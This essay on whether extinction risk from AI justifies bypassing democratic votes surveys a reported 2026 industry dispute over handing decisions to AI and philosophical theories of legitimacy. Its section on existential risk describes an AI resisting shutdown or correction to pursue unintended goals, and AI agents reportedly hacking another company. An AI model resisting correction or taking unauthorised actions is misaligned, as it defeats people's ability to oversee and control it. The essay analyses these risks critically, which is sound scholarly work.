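# Does the Risk of Human Extinction Justify Bypassing Democratic Procedure on AI?

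## What is the dispute, and what counts as bypassing democratic procedure?

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence believe that it could kill everyone. Democracies leave decisions about public dangers to elected legislatures and the officials who answer to them, but legislatures are slow and divided, and they may refuse to act. Political philosophers and people who work on AI safety disagree about what would be permissible if a legislature declined to act on a sound warning. Some hold that institutions exist to make people's lives go well, so a danger to everyone could justify experts or a strong executive acting without voters' consent. Their opponents answer that being correct doesn't give anyone the right to rule, or that high stakes make unaccountable power more dangerous.

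### The argument of November 2026

A related dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article described a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (systems that far surpass human intelligence). According to Mills's sources, some employees think that people will hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. On this view, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational and perhaps unethical. Proponents use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive much less.

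Rival executives had already attacked this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in return for all human agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

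Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within hours that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said his view was "mixed" on letting it do jobs such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

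Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover to AI, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial matches his public record, but adds that no AI company has a workable alternative to letting AIs take charge, short of not building superintelligence. A month earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share the intuition that this change is inevitable, which is different from thinking it good.

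This dispute was about rule by machines, while the older question is about people overriding other people to keep everyone alive. The same principles apply to both. Extinction is the extreme case of lost security, so Amodei's "never", read literally, forbids trading away legitimacy even to save humanity, and this applies to scientists and presidents as much as to machines. The argument that Mills reports is also general. It implies that whoever decides best should decide, which could equally be used to argue that a committee of scientists should override voters.

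### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an inescapable tyranny. The second half of this definition matters here because a government that took unlimited power to prevent extinction might cause such a loss.

The most familiar fear about AI is that a system better than people at planning, research and breaking into computers will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it, since either would interfere with its goals, and if it were far enough ahead of them, they could do neither. Disaster could also come without any system resisting human control. Companies could replace workers with AI, governments could come to live on taxes from AI profits and need their citizens less, and people could gradually lose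 the leverage that kept institutions working for them.

Researchers have worried about this for many years, but AI systems now do more by themselves. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each version speeds up work on the next. If AI systems came to build their successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement, their abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. Amodei accepts that it would not be safe for Claude to build its successors fully autonomously. In the summer, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders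 warn AI could kill all humans* that his warning came days after OpenAI's leaders had called the technology's new phase scary and uncontrollable.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay on the mood in San Francisco, reports that people there constantly discuss the probability of extinction and that many put it at 10 per cent or higher. These figures are personal judgements, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against. The Hugging Face hack is evidence that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions, but it is far from evidence that they could defeat humanity. Teslo also remarks that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), complains that earlier alarmists called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The danger is therefore serious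 enough to plan for, but the people who know the systems best disagree about its size.

### Legitimacy, authority and the theories behind them

In *Defending the purely instrumental account*, the philosopher Richard Arneson asks when government coercion is morally legitimate. A body is legitimate in this sense if it is morally permissible for it to make and enforce binding decisions. A tax office, for example, is legitimate if it does no wrong in collecting a tax and fining those who refuse to pay. A popular dictator may still lack legitimacy.

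Authority is the power to create duties to obey, which goes beyond permission to coerce. If a city council has authority over speed limits, a driver ought to keep to 50 kilometres an hour, even on an empty road where 70 would be safe, simply because the council set the limit.

Instrumentalism is the view that outcomes justify political institutions. An instrumentalist would replace an elected water board with appointed engineers if that gave residents better water and made nothing else worse. Arneson holds that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because its operation over time has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He is judging a form of government over its whole run, against alternatives that could really exist. People who argue for bypassing a vote usually consider a single decision and imagine that the right people would make it. Arneson also agrees, with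 qualifications, that a legitimate government must be democratic. An instrumentalist can therefore firmly support democracy, and one who wants to set aside a particular vote still has to show that a practice of setting votes aside would have better results.

Proceduralists think that a decision gets at least some of its legitimacy from being made fairly, whatever its outcome. If ten flatmates vote six to four to paint the kitchen green, the four have a reason to accept the result whether or not green is a good colour. A proceduralist can still hold that a terrible enough result outweighs a fair vote, because fairness may be only one source of legitimacy.

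Epistocracy is rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. A state that gave two votes to everyone who passed an economics exam would be mildly epistocratic. People often confuse epistocracy with instrumentalism, but an instrumentalist who doubts that the examiners would stay honest has a good reason to reject epistocracy.

This report uses Arneson's working definition of democracy, in which every adult who lives in a country, other than temporary residents, can become a citizen, and citizens are free to vote and stand in free elections that determine who makes the laws and holds the top offices. A binding decision departs from democratic procedure when someone makes it without, or against, the authorisation of the people whom democratic rules entitle to decide.

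### A halt that the legislature has refused

Suppose that most of the leading AI developers work in a single democratic country. They make their models in training runs, long computations in which a model learns from data. A bill would ban every run above a certain size for two years. Most of the government's scientific advisers put the chance that the next generation of models will escape control and kill everyone at 10 per cent, and the rest call that number guesswork. A halt would lower the risk but not remove it, because laboratories abroad could continue, and it would delay new medicines and eliminate jobs. The legislature hears all of this and rejects the bill. Someone with the means to impose the halt anyway then considers doing so.

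The refusal makes this harder than the case that people in the industry usually describe, in which the legislature is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An official who acts while legislators are still deliberating does so without their authorisation, but can at least hope that they would have agreed. After they have voted against the bill, the official no longer has that excuse. Polls showing that most voters wanted the halt would not help much either, because a poll does not give an official the authority to act.

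There are three things to ask about the halt, and they can have different answers:

- Is it wise? That depends on the danger, on how much a halt would reduce it, and on what two years of delay would cost.
- May the body in question impose it? This is a question about legitimacy.
- Must the developers obey? This is a question about authority.

A legislature could be entitled to enforce a halt even if ordering it was foolish, and the advisers could be right about the danger yet have no more right to close a data centre than any other well-informed group. Legitimacy is also possible without authority. A bystander may wrestle the detonator from a stranger who is about to set off a bomb, but doing so does not give the bystander authority to order the stranger around next week. Similarly, an agency might do nothing wrong by cutting the electricity to a dangerous training run, even if the engineers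 had no duty to follow its instructions. The engineers might still have a duty to stop because of the danger to other people, but they would have that duty even if the agency did not exist.

Evidence that AI is dangerous is directly relevant only to whether the halt is wise. Concluding that someone may impose it also requires a theory of legitimacy, the step people most often skip.

### Six ways to impose it

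The halt could come about in very different ways, and only some of them bypass anyone.

| Who imposes the halt | Within democratic procedure if | A departure once |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator, under a safety statute | the statute covers the case and legislators can change it | the regulator stretches the statute to reach something it plainly does not cover |
| The president, under constitutional emergency powers | the constitution's conditions hold and the legislature or courts can end the emergency | the emergency is a pretext, or outlasts its legal term |
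| An expert board with a veto over the elected government | an ordinary majority can overrule or abolish the board | no elected body can overrule it |
| Officials acting in secret | a law permits the action and elected overseers know of it | they act outside the law or hide the action from those overseers |
| A private developer | it halts its own runs | it forces a halt on others, for instance by disabling their computers |
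| An AI system | officials lawfully give it a defined task and can take the task back | nobody authorised it to decide, or nobody can reverse what it decides |

The vote against the bill complicates the regulator's case. If an older statute clearly gives the regulator power over dangerous computing, a halt under that statute is not a departure from democratic procedure, even though the legislature has just declined to order one. Legislators who object to the halt can repeal the statute. But if the statute concerns something unrelated, such as faulty household appliances, the regulator is only pretending to have authorisation.

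The expert board is the hardest case to classify. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, and few people call that a coup, since legislators created the bank and could take its powers back. But a board whose veto no majority can lift is epistocracy within one field. Voters might have approved it in a referendum, which would be real authorisation, but today's voters could not withdraw it. Whether the board counts as a full departure from democratic procedure depends on how much weight today's voters should have relative to past voters, a difficulty that constitutional courts also raise.

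A private company that goes on training a model within the law orders nobody to do anything, so its actions are not "binding" and, on this definition, do not depart from democratic procedure. Critics such as Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, object that the companies have in effect decided for everyone and that no one voted for it.

Delegation to AI systems can be minor, as when a ministry uses one to sort reports from data centres. At the other extreme is a proposal from the essayist Scott Alexander, quoted by Teslo, to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones they wanted it to have. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most people's consent would come in. A legislature could authorise the handover by vote, but later electorates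 would then have nothing to decide.

Much of the November dispute came from failing to distinguish these cases. Mills's report groups Amodei's remarks on safety-critical decisions, autonomous weapons, scientific research and the distribution of wealth under a single question about human agency. The Straits Times quotes, without context, his prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around. Mills explains that the context was research laboratories, where an AI might one day supervise the work as a professor supervises graduate students. An AI directing a laboratory would bypass democracy no more than a professor directing one does. Wang was objecting to something different, the handover of society to AI. Mowshowitz points out that people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they let it write code.

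Arguments about the halt make the same mistake of confusing power that a legislature can take back with power that it cannot. A critic hears a defense of a regulator with statutory powers as a plea for dictatorship. Someone else argues that because central banks work tolerably well, safety experts should have a veto nobody can lift, but central bank independence was easy to accept because it could be revoked. Most proposals to regulate AI belong in the top row of the table and do not bypass democratic procedure. The real disagreement is about whether officials or experts should be able to impose the halt after the legislature has said no, with the legislature unable to overrule them.

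## Why might the danger of extinction justify bypassing a vote?

Anyone who wants to impose the halt after the legislature has rejected it must explain why the vote doesn't settle the matter. Arneson would start by denying that citizens have a basic right to decide and holding that voting matters only because of its results. The political philosopher John Halstead instead argues that even philosophers who believe in such a right agree that a bad enough outcome overrides it.

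### Does anyone have a right to a vote?

In *Defending the purely instrumental account*, Arneson argues that democracy is legitimate only because of its results, which rules out a right to vote that holds regardless of results. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) explains his view with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them. If one person's ownership of a field keeps someone else from farming it better, the owner is wasting it. Arneson thinks the same about political power. Most people now agree that nobles had no right to rule just because they were born noble, and he thinks people likewise have no right to an equal say just because they were born into a modern society.

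A democrat can object that aristocracy was wrong because it put some people above others, which equal votes don't do. But Arneson further argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains, that political power is power over other people. A citizen who votes for the halt, for example, is voting to close somebody else's laboratory. Arneson holds that such power can be justified only by its protecting the interests or rights of the people subject to it. He concludes that any distribution of power, even an equal one, can be justified only by the quality of the decisions it leads to.

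This argument depends on what counts as an interest. People may have an interest in seeing that their government treats them as equals, and an equal vote may be part of that, which is roughly the view of the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, argues that equality could be one of the results by which we judge a government, and that voting doesn't guarantee it. He imagines a society much like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where Catholics can vote and speak freely but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them.

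Arneson also describes five strangers stranded on a steep mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers who have guided people out of trouble before, and two are novices. The novices want an equal say because the decisions affect everybody equally. The mountaineers, who are stronger, force the novices to accept their decisions, and Arneson sides with them. In his view, nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

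The novices may have a weak right to a say that we fail to notice because the danger is so great. Arneson replies that government always involves high stakes, so a right that weak would never affect how a country ought to be run. He also reduces the danger to broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and still finds that the novices have no right to a say. We may also accept the mountaineers' rule only because it will soon be over. Arneson therefore imagines a mountain so tall that the climbers spend their whole lives descending it, and he thinks the case for the mountaineers' rule is no weaker.

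The lifelong version is harder to accept. It works only if the gap in competence stays the same, but over decades the novices would learn to climb and the mountaineers would get used to giving orders. The advisers who want to halt AI training also lack the mountaineers' record of getting people down alive, because no civilisation has faced this danger before and survived it.

Arneson's other example is about obedience. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training. Everyone who can help without sacrificing too much has a duty to do so, but they will save all the refugees only if the lifeguards organise them. Arneson concludes that the sunbathers' duty to rescue the refugees gives them a duty to obey the lifeguards. By the same reasoning, AI developers could have a duty to obey a competent body that ordered a halt, even if no legislature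 had authorised it. But everyone on the beach can see people drowning, whereas in the halt case some of the government's own scientists aren't sure that the danger exists.

An instrumentalist doesn't have to accept such a duty. The philosopher Matthias Brinkmann defends an instrumentalist theory of legitimacy on which power is permissible to the extent that it effectively promotes justice. According to the *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann* (2025), power can be legitimate on his theory without anyone having a duty to obey it.

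Arneson's account doesn't give experts a right to rule. He discusses an argument that people who know the most important political truths have a unique claim to rule if they aren't selfish or corrupt. The philosopher David Copp states this argument without endorsing it, and Arneson rejects it because people's lives might go worse even if experts wrote better laws. Voting may encourage public spirit and a willingness to cooperate, which people would lose under expert rule. So advisers who are certain about the danger from AI can't conclude from this alone that they may bypass a vote. They have to show that letting advisers do so would have better results overall.

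Although Arneson supports democracy, he thinks this century may bring problems that call for authoritarian solutions. His example is climate change, where voters would have to make sacrifices for future generations and poor people abroad. But he adds that a fault in democracy doesn't show that another system would do better, just as a market failure doesn't show that government regulation would succeed.

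### Halstead's argument

Many philosophers reject Arneson's starting point and think that fairness gives people a claim to an equal say. Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, argues that this makes much less practical difference than they suppose. His argument has six steps:

1. Some outcomes are severely unjust no matter how people decided on them. Genocide is unjust even after a fair vote. Halstead calls such outcomes high-stakes errors.
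2. Suppose that every democratic procedure a country could use would produce a high-stakes error, and that some undemocratic procedure would not. Then the country ought to use the undemocratic procedure. This is high-stakes instrumentalism.
3. Almost all democratic theorists accept this principle, including many who are known as proceduralists.
4. Existing democracies frequently make high-stakes errors in most areas of policy.
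5. In most areas of policy, some undemocratic procedures would avoid these errors and no democratic procedure would. Halstead calls this the "Superiority of Undemocratic Procedures".
6. Therefore existing democracies ought to use undemocratic procedures in most areas of policy.

The conclusion follows from high-stakes instrumentalism and the superiority of undemocratic procedures, but Halstead doesn't set out to defend either premise. He wants to show that theorists are committed to high-stakes instrumentalism, although he also remarks that it would be hard to deny. He says he is unsure whether undemocratic procedures are superior. He does defend his survey of theorists and the claim that democracies frequently make terrible mistakes. If he is right about both, democratic theorists can't dismiss rule by experts merely because it is unfair, and must consider whether it would work.

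For Halstead, a high-stakes error must be an injustice, and one that doesn't depend on how the decision came about. (If two people bet £10 on a fair coin, it's just for the winner to get the money, but only because of the toss.) This is narrower than "a very bad outcome", since an asteroid that nobody could have stopped would be a catastrophe but not an injustice. Halstead uses the narrower definition because the philosophers he wants to persuade think that only other people's rights limit the right to democratic decisions. A utilitarian, who cares about total welfare, could use "a very bad outcome" instead.

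Pure instrumentalists like Arneson accept the principle easily, since they would give up a democratic procedure to avoid even a mild injustice. Some theorists value democracy for its fairness, but only as long as it produces no injustice at all. Many more will accept mild injustice for the sake of democracy, but not severe injustice. Halstead puts Christiano in this group, because Christiano thinks democratic institutions must protect democracy itself, liberal rights and an economic minimum. Joshua Cohen thinks political equality normally takes priority, except when it conflicts with "the most fundamental requirements of justice". John Rawls thinks a majority may choose an economy that does less for the poor than justice requires, but may not deny them their basic needs.

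Theorists can reach this position in two ways. They may think that severe injustice outweighs people's right to decide, so overriding a vote is correct but regrettable. Or they may think that nobody has a right to vote for severe injustice, so there is nothing to regret. Halstead doesn't need to choose between these views, because both support using the undemocratic procedure.

Halstead names one possible exception, Jeremy Waldron, whose book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) arguably treats fair procedure as all that matters. But according to Halstead, Waldron appears to have moved away from this position in two 2006 papers.

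### Applying it to the refused halt

To get from high-stakes instrumentalism to imposing the halt, someone needs at least four more premises, and most of them are empirical.

| Premise | Kind | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| A country ought to use an undemocratic procedure if nothing else will prevent a severe injustice | Moral | A strict proceduralist |
| Exposing everyone to a 10 per cent chance of death is a severe injustice, even for the sake of earlier medicines and more jobs | Moral | Someone who thinks that a people may choose to run a large risk for large benefits |
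| The chance really is about 10 per cent, and a two-year halt would substantially reduce it | Empirical | The advisers who call the number guesswork |
| No democratic procedure that is still available would produce a halt in time | Empirical | Anyone with another democratic procedure to propose |
| The people imposing the halt would make it work and would not commit a comparable injustice themselves | Mostly empirical | Anyone who distrusts them, or who expects laboratories abroad to continue |

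A person can accept the premise in the top row and still reject the halt because of a premise in any other row. Conditional principles ordinarily work this way. Most people agree that breaking a window is right if that's the only way to save a child from a fire, but that doesn't permit breaking one when the house isn't burning or the door is unlocked.

Halstead's principle also does not fit the case exactly, because it concerns what procedures would actually produce. If the advisers are right, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next generation of models will kill nobody, in which case the legislature's refusal would produce no catastrophe. To apply the principle, we have to treat the risk itself as the injustice. This is a reasonable extension, and Halstead does something similar with climate policy. He calls democracies' failure to cut emissions severely unjust partly because of a more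 than 1 per cent risk of warming above 6 °C.

A halt would also leave some of the danger in place. If it lowered the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, the remaining chance of killing everyone would still look like a severe injustice. The undemocratic procedure would then not avoid a high-stakes error either, and strictly speaking the principle would not favour either procedure. Its defender would have to say we should choose whichever procedure leaves less severe injustice. This is plausible, but it turns a clear test into a question of degree, and the defender then needs to know how much the halt would reduce the danger and what damage the override would do.

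Whether any democratic procedure would help depends on why the halt was rejected. Halstead argues that none would help with other policies because voters have mistaken beliefs, and any institution that responds to voters will repeat their mistakes. He tests whether a policy is democratically produced by asking whether it would change if majority opinion changed. If most voters agree with the legislators who rejected the halt, a second vote or a referendum would probably fail too, and Halstead's reasoning applies. But if most voters want the halt and the companies' lobbyists defeated it, the public hasn't made a mistake, and a procedure that gave voters more influence might produce the halt. A poll can show that democratic options remain, although it can't authorise an official to act.

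Halstead explicitly leaves room for such options. The present democratic procedure might produce a severe injustice that either another democratic procedure or an undemocratic one would avoid. High-stakes instrumentalism would then require abandoning the present procedure, but it wouldn't determine which alternative to choose. Someone who values democracy for its fairness would have a good reason to choose the democratic one.

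Intermediate procedures restrict what voters and legislators can do without removing them. For instance, a law could require that a fund be spent on AI safety but let elected officials decide how. A standing statute could order a pause whenever testers found certain dangerous abilities in a model, unless the legislature voted to lift it. Arneson mentions Alexander Guerrero's proposal to choose a small group of citizens by lot, give them time and resources to learn about an issue, and let them decide it by majority vote. If everyone had the same chance of selection, this would arguably be democratic even by Halstead's standard, which requires only equal opportunities to influence decisions. A legislature that had just rejected the halt might refuse to set up any of these procedures, and an emergency might leave no time for them, but anyone who wants to override the vote has to show that this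 is the case.

### Do the theorists' exceptions cover more than courts?

Halstead's survey is good evidence of what theorists think majorities may not do, but weaker evidence of who they think may stop them. In the passages he quotes, theorists set limits on majorities, such as that they may not take away basic liberties or leave people destitute. Constitutional courts usually enforce such limits, mostly by striking laws down. But to impose the halt, someone would have to make a rule that the legislature had declined to make and then use force against anyone who broke it. Halstead also moves quickly from permission to obligation. He reports that Christiano's theory permits us to use undemocratic institutions to protect fundamental rights, and shortly afterwards that Christiano accepts that we ought to use them against severe injustice.

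Halstead's definition of democracy makes the agreement look broader than it is. He calls a procedure democratic only if it gives everyone equal influence over decisions, or equal opportunities for influence. By that standard, a court that overrides a majority is undemocratic even if an elected government created it, and so is an independent central bank even if legislators can take back its powers. He suggests considering whether to put experts in charge of drug policy, which a legislature could vote to do. A theorist could therefore accept many of the procedures Halstead calls undemocratic and still reject every attempt to impose a policy on a legislature that had refused it.

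Halstead would question this distinction. He asks why, if judicial review is a good way to protect freedom of religion, expert control wouldn't be a good way to prevent injustice in drug policy. His question is harder to answer when everyone's life is at stake, because people need to be alive to practise a religion. A theorist who accepts judicial protection for worship but no similar protection for survival owes an explanation.

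One explanation is that courts exist largely to stop majorities from abusing minorities. Halstead himself appeals to tyranny over minorities to explain why the principle is so hard to deny. Legislators who reject the halt aren't singling anyone out, since they and their voters would die too. This weakens the comparison with courts but doesn't fully defeat it, because citizens who wanted the halt would die from a gamble they had opposed, and people in other countries would die without having had a vote.

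The survey probably shows that most democratic theorists would deny that a majority has a right to risk everyone's life, but it doesn't show that they would let a president or a group of scientists take over the decision.

### One decision or a whole system?

Arneson's formula applies to a form of government over its whole life, while Halstead's principle can apply to a single decision. Under that principle, if an undemocratic procedure would prevent a severe injustice in one instance, we ought to use it then, even if we go back to voting the next day.

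These two tests can give different answers about the halt. Suppose a country's scientific advisers may override the legislature whenever they are convinced that a technology could kill everyone. Over fifty years, that country might do worse than one that never allows overrides, because some overrides would be mistaken and in others the danger would be an excuse. Arneson's test would then favour the country without overrides. But the advisers might be right on this occasion, and someone who believes them can reasonably ask why the average quality of overrides matters when everyone is about to die.

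A partial answer is that an override would affect later decisions too. Other officials would cite it to justify acting on their own convictions, and legislators might stop funding advisers who could turn against them. Even an instrumentalist who judges acts individually has to count these effects. The usual reply is that a country has to survive to enjoy good institutions. That is true, but its force is limited because, on the advisers' own figure, the country has a 90 per cent chance of surviving without any halt, and in all of those futures people would have to live with the precedent set by the override.

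The philosopher Jake Monaghan argues that a procedure's long-run reliability is not enough to make a particular decision legitimate. In his view, the procedure must also not have failed predictably in that case, and its failures must not fall disproportionately on certain people. If legislatures predictably underrate unprecedented dangers, a vote against the halt may carry less moral weight than a vote on income tax. This is probably the best way for someone who respects democratic procedure to argue that this vote was different. But the people who replace the legislature must pass the same test, and scientists who have spent their careers warning about AI could err just as predictably in the other direction. Even if the legislature's decision lacked legitimacy, that would not give the advisers legitimacy.

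### Would overriding ever stop?

Halstead argues that high-stakes errors are routine, so the principle would not be limited to cases like extinction. For example, when he was writing, selling 10 grams of ecstasy in Florida carried a sentence of three to thirty years, although by the figures he cites horse riding causes acute harm once in every 350 outings and ecstasy once in every 10,000 exposures. In 2010, American jails and prisons held 560,000 people for non-violent drug offences. His other examples include the war on terror, climate policy, factory farming, low spending on foreign aid, and immigration controls. He mentions the failure to deal with existential risks only in a list of further candidates, next to poor road safety policy and the ban on paying kidney donors.

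Someone who uses the principle to justify a halt on AI training would therefore have trouble limiting it to AI. If Halstead is right about these injustices, and if experts could prevent them, the same reasoning would justify letting experts open borders and close factory farms whatever voters thought. He accepts this and regards it as a reason to study whether experts would do better. Others will see it as a sign that something is wrong with the principle.

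People would also disagree about when to use it. One official might believe that abortion is killing, and another that banning it violates women's basic rights. Each would see a severe injustice in the other's preferred law. Halstead tries to avoid this problem by choosing cases where nearly all reasonable moral theories agree. But on immigration he claims only that a majority of them agree, and people who disagree about politics tend to disagree about which theories are reasonable.

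A defender can reply that the principle depends on what is really unjust, so it gives no permission to an official who is mistaken about injustice. That is correct, but it doesn't help anyone tell which official is mistaken. Brinkmann argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that a person of average mental capacities may be unable to find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate, partly because injustice can make power illegitimate and can be hard to recognise. High-stakes instrumentalism could therefore be true and still be a bad rule to give officials, who would have to act on their own opinion of when it applied.

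The obvious fix is to restrict the principle to extinction. There is a good reason to do so, since extinction is irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad drug law and release the prisoners. But the principle would also have to cover permanent tyranny, and people who feared that an override would lead to tyranny could then use a similar argument to resist it.

The restricted principle still needs a probability threshold. If a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to override a vote, it isn't clear whether 1 per cent would be, or one in a million. A utilitarian can multiply the probability by the size of the loss, but the loss is so large that very small probabilities might then justify overriding votes all the time. Theorists who believe in rights often can't do this calculation because they refuse to put all outcomes on one scale. They can fairly answer that moral thresholds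 are always fuzzy and that we can still recognise clear cases. Nobody thinks experts should overrule a vote because they have found a budget that is 0.1 per cent more efficient. An asteroid that every astronomer could see approaching would be a clear case for overriding one.

The halt falls somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* leaves open whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to citizens' lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust enough, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the problem. The threat from AI could be that large, and the legislature may well have failed. But the evidence about what to do is not robust, because the government's scientists disagree about the size of the danger and nobody knows how much a two-year halt in one country would reduce it.

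## Why might democratic procedure still bind when extinction is possible?

Most of the theorists in Halstead's survey would deny that a majority may gamble with everyone's life. But they disagree about why votes bind people, and so about what would make the vote against the halt stop binding. Even if that vote stopped binding, that wouldn't settle who may act.

### Christiano and public equality

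Thomas Christiano thinks a society should advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that requires. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he defends a further requirement called public equality, which says that a society must treat people as equals in a way that each of them can see. A wise official who privately gave every citizen's interests the same weight would not meet this requirement, because nobody could tell. Equal votes do meet it, since even the losers can see that they had as much say as the winners.

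On this view, the vote against the halt has authority even if it was foolish. An official who imposed the halt anyway would be placing his own judgement above that of his fellow citizens in a way they could all see.

Christiano argues, however, that an assembly loses its authority if it knowingly passes a law that violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, and that public equality also requires an economic minimum. A vote has authority because it expresses people's equality, so a vote to take that equality away from some of them has no authority to weigh against anything else. He gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If democratic decisions always carried some weight, this one ought to stand because the harm is small, but he thinks it clearly shouldn't.

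Risking extinction doesn't necessarily cross these limits, even though death ends all of a person's rights. The legislators who rejected the halt didn't vote to kill anyone, and they exposed themselves to the same danger as everyone else. Christiano is concerned with violations that an assembly commits knowingly and that the public can clearly see, and a vote based on a disputed forecast meets neither condition. It would be different if the legislators accepted the 10 per cent figure, built shelters for themselves and let the training runs continue, because they would then be treating other people's lives as worth less than their own.

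Survival might limit a vote's authority in another way. Christiano distinguishes between limits that come from the values behind democracy and limits based on other principles, and he mostly discusses the first kind. If survival is one of those other principles, it would probably outweigh the vote without cancelling its authority. Officials would then still owe the vote some respect, so they would have to show that the danger was great enough to justify overriding it, and they could override it no more than necessary.

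This leaves open who may act. Christiano thinks a court may strike down laws that violate public equality, but only if it reliably strikes down those laws and leaves others alone. He isn't sure that American courts pass this test. Even when a court is right, he thinks it would have been better for the legislature to make the same decision. An expert board that wanted to impose the halt should similarly have to show that it reliably stops dangerous technologies and leaves safe ones alone. No board has such a record for technologies that could cause extinction.

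### Kolodny and Viehoff on social equality

Niko Kolodny argues that people have a complaint against being placed below someone else, as a servant is below a master, even if the master is kind. States have the final say and use force, and most people can't easily leave them, so anyone with more control over the state than other people would be their superior, even an expert who was always right. Giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence the state's decisions removes that complaint.

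Voters who reject the halt don't make anyone inferior, whereas scientists who imposed it would be putting themselves above everyone else. But Kolodny treats being made inferior as one complaint among others, and people also have claims to have their lives go better. Nobody would choose certain death over two weeks under a superior. If overriding a vote is ever permissible, his view gives a reason to prefer a halt that expires on a fixed date and is imposed by officials whom the legislature can dismiss and the courts can punish, because it would create much less hierarchy than a standing power to order halts.

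Daniel Viehoff bases the duty to obey democratic decisions on social equality. Suppose some friends disagree about where to go on holiday, and the richest threatens to go alone unless the others give in. If they are really equals, his money shouldn't settle the matter, and a vote lets them decide without it. Viehoff argues that when citizens obey democratic decisions, they similarly keep unequal power from shaping their relationship. By this argument, an official who could impose the halt because he controls the electricity grid ought to set that advantage aside.

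The duty has limits, even among friends. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel to avoid a lorry that nobody else has seen isn't claiming to be the others' superior, though he might be if he grabbed it on a hunch about the brakes. The advisers think they have seen a danger that others have missed, while their critics think they only have a hunch.

### Waldron and disagreement

In *Law and Disagreement*, Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree about justice but still need common laws. A rule such as "follow the vote unless the result is gravely unjust" can't settle their dispute because they will disagree about when it applies, as with Halstead's principle. Majority voting lets them decide while giving each person's view the same weight. Waldron mainly uses this argument against judges who strike down legislation to protect rights.

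If we extend this argument to the halt, the vote binds even though survival may be at stake. The legislators had already heard that the next models might kill everyone, and that risk was what they were voting about, so the advisers can't cite it again to override the vote. They can publish better evidence, campaign against the legislators who voted no, and ask for another vote.

Of these views, this is the hardest to reconcile with overriding the legislature, and Halstead thinks Waldron later moved away from it. It applies only when there is real disagreement. If nobody doubted the danger and the legislators refused to act because a company had bribed them, Waldron's argument wouldn't support their decision.

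### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

David Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough to explain why votes bind. If it were, a country could toss a coin instead of holding an election. The coin would treat everyone equally, since nobody could influence the result, and it would be much cheaper. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that we reject the coin because we expect voting and public discussion to produce better decisions than chance would. He compares democracy to a jury. A jailer shouldn't release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have little reason to respect the verdict if juries convicted people at random.

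Experts may do even better than voters, but Estlund denies that this would give them a right to rule. He accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patients' consent.

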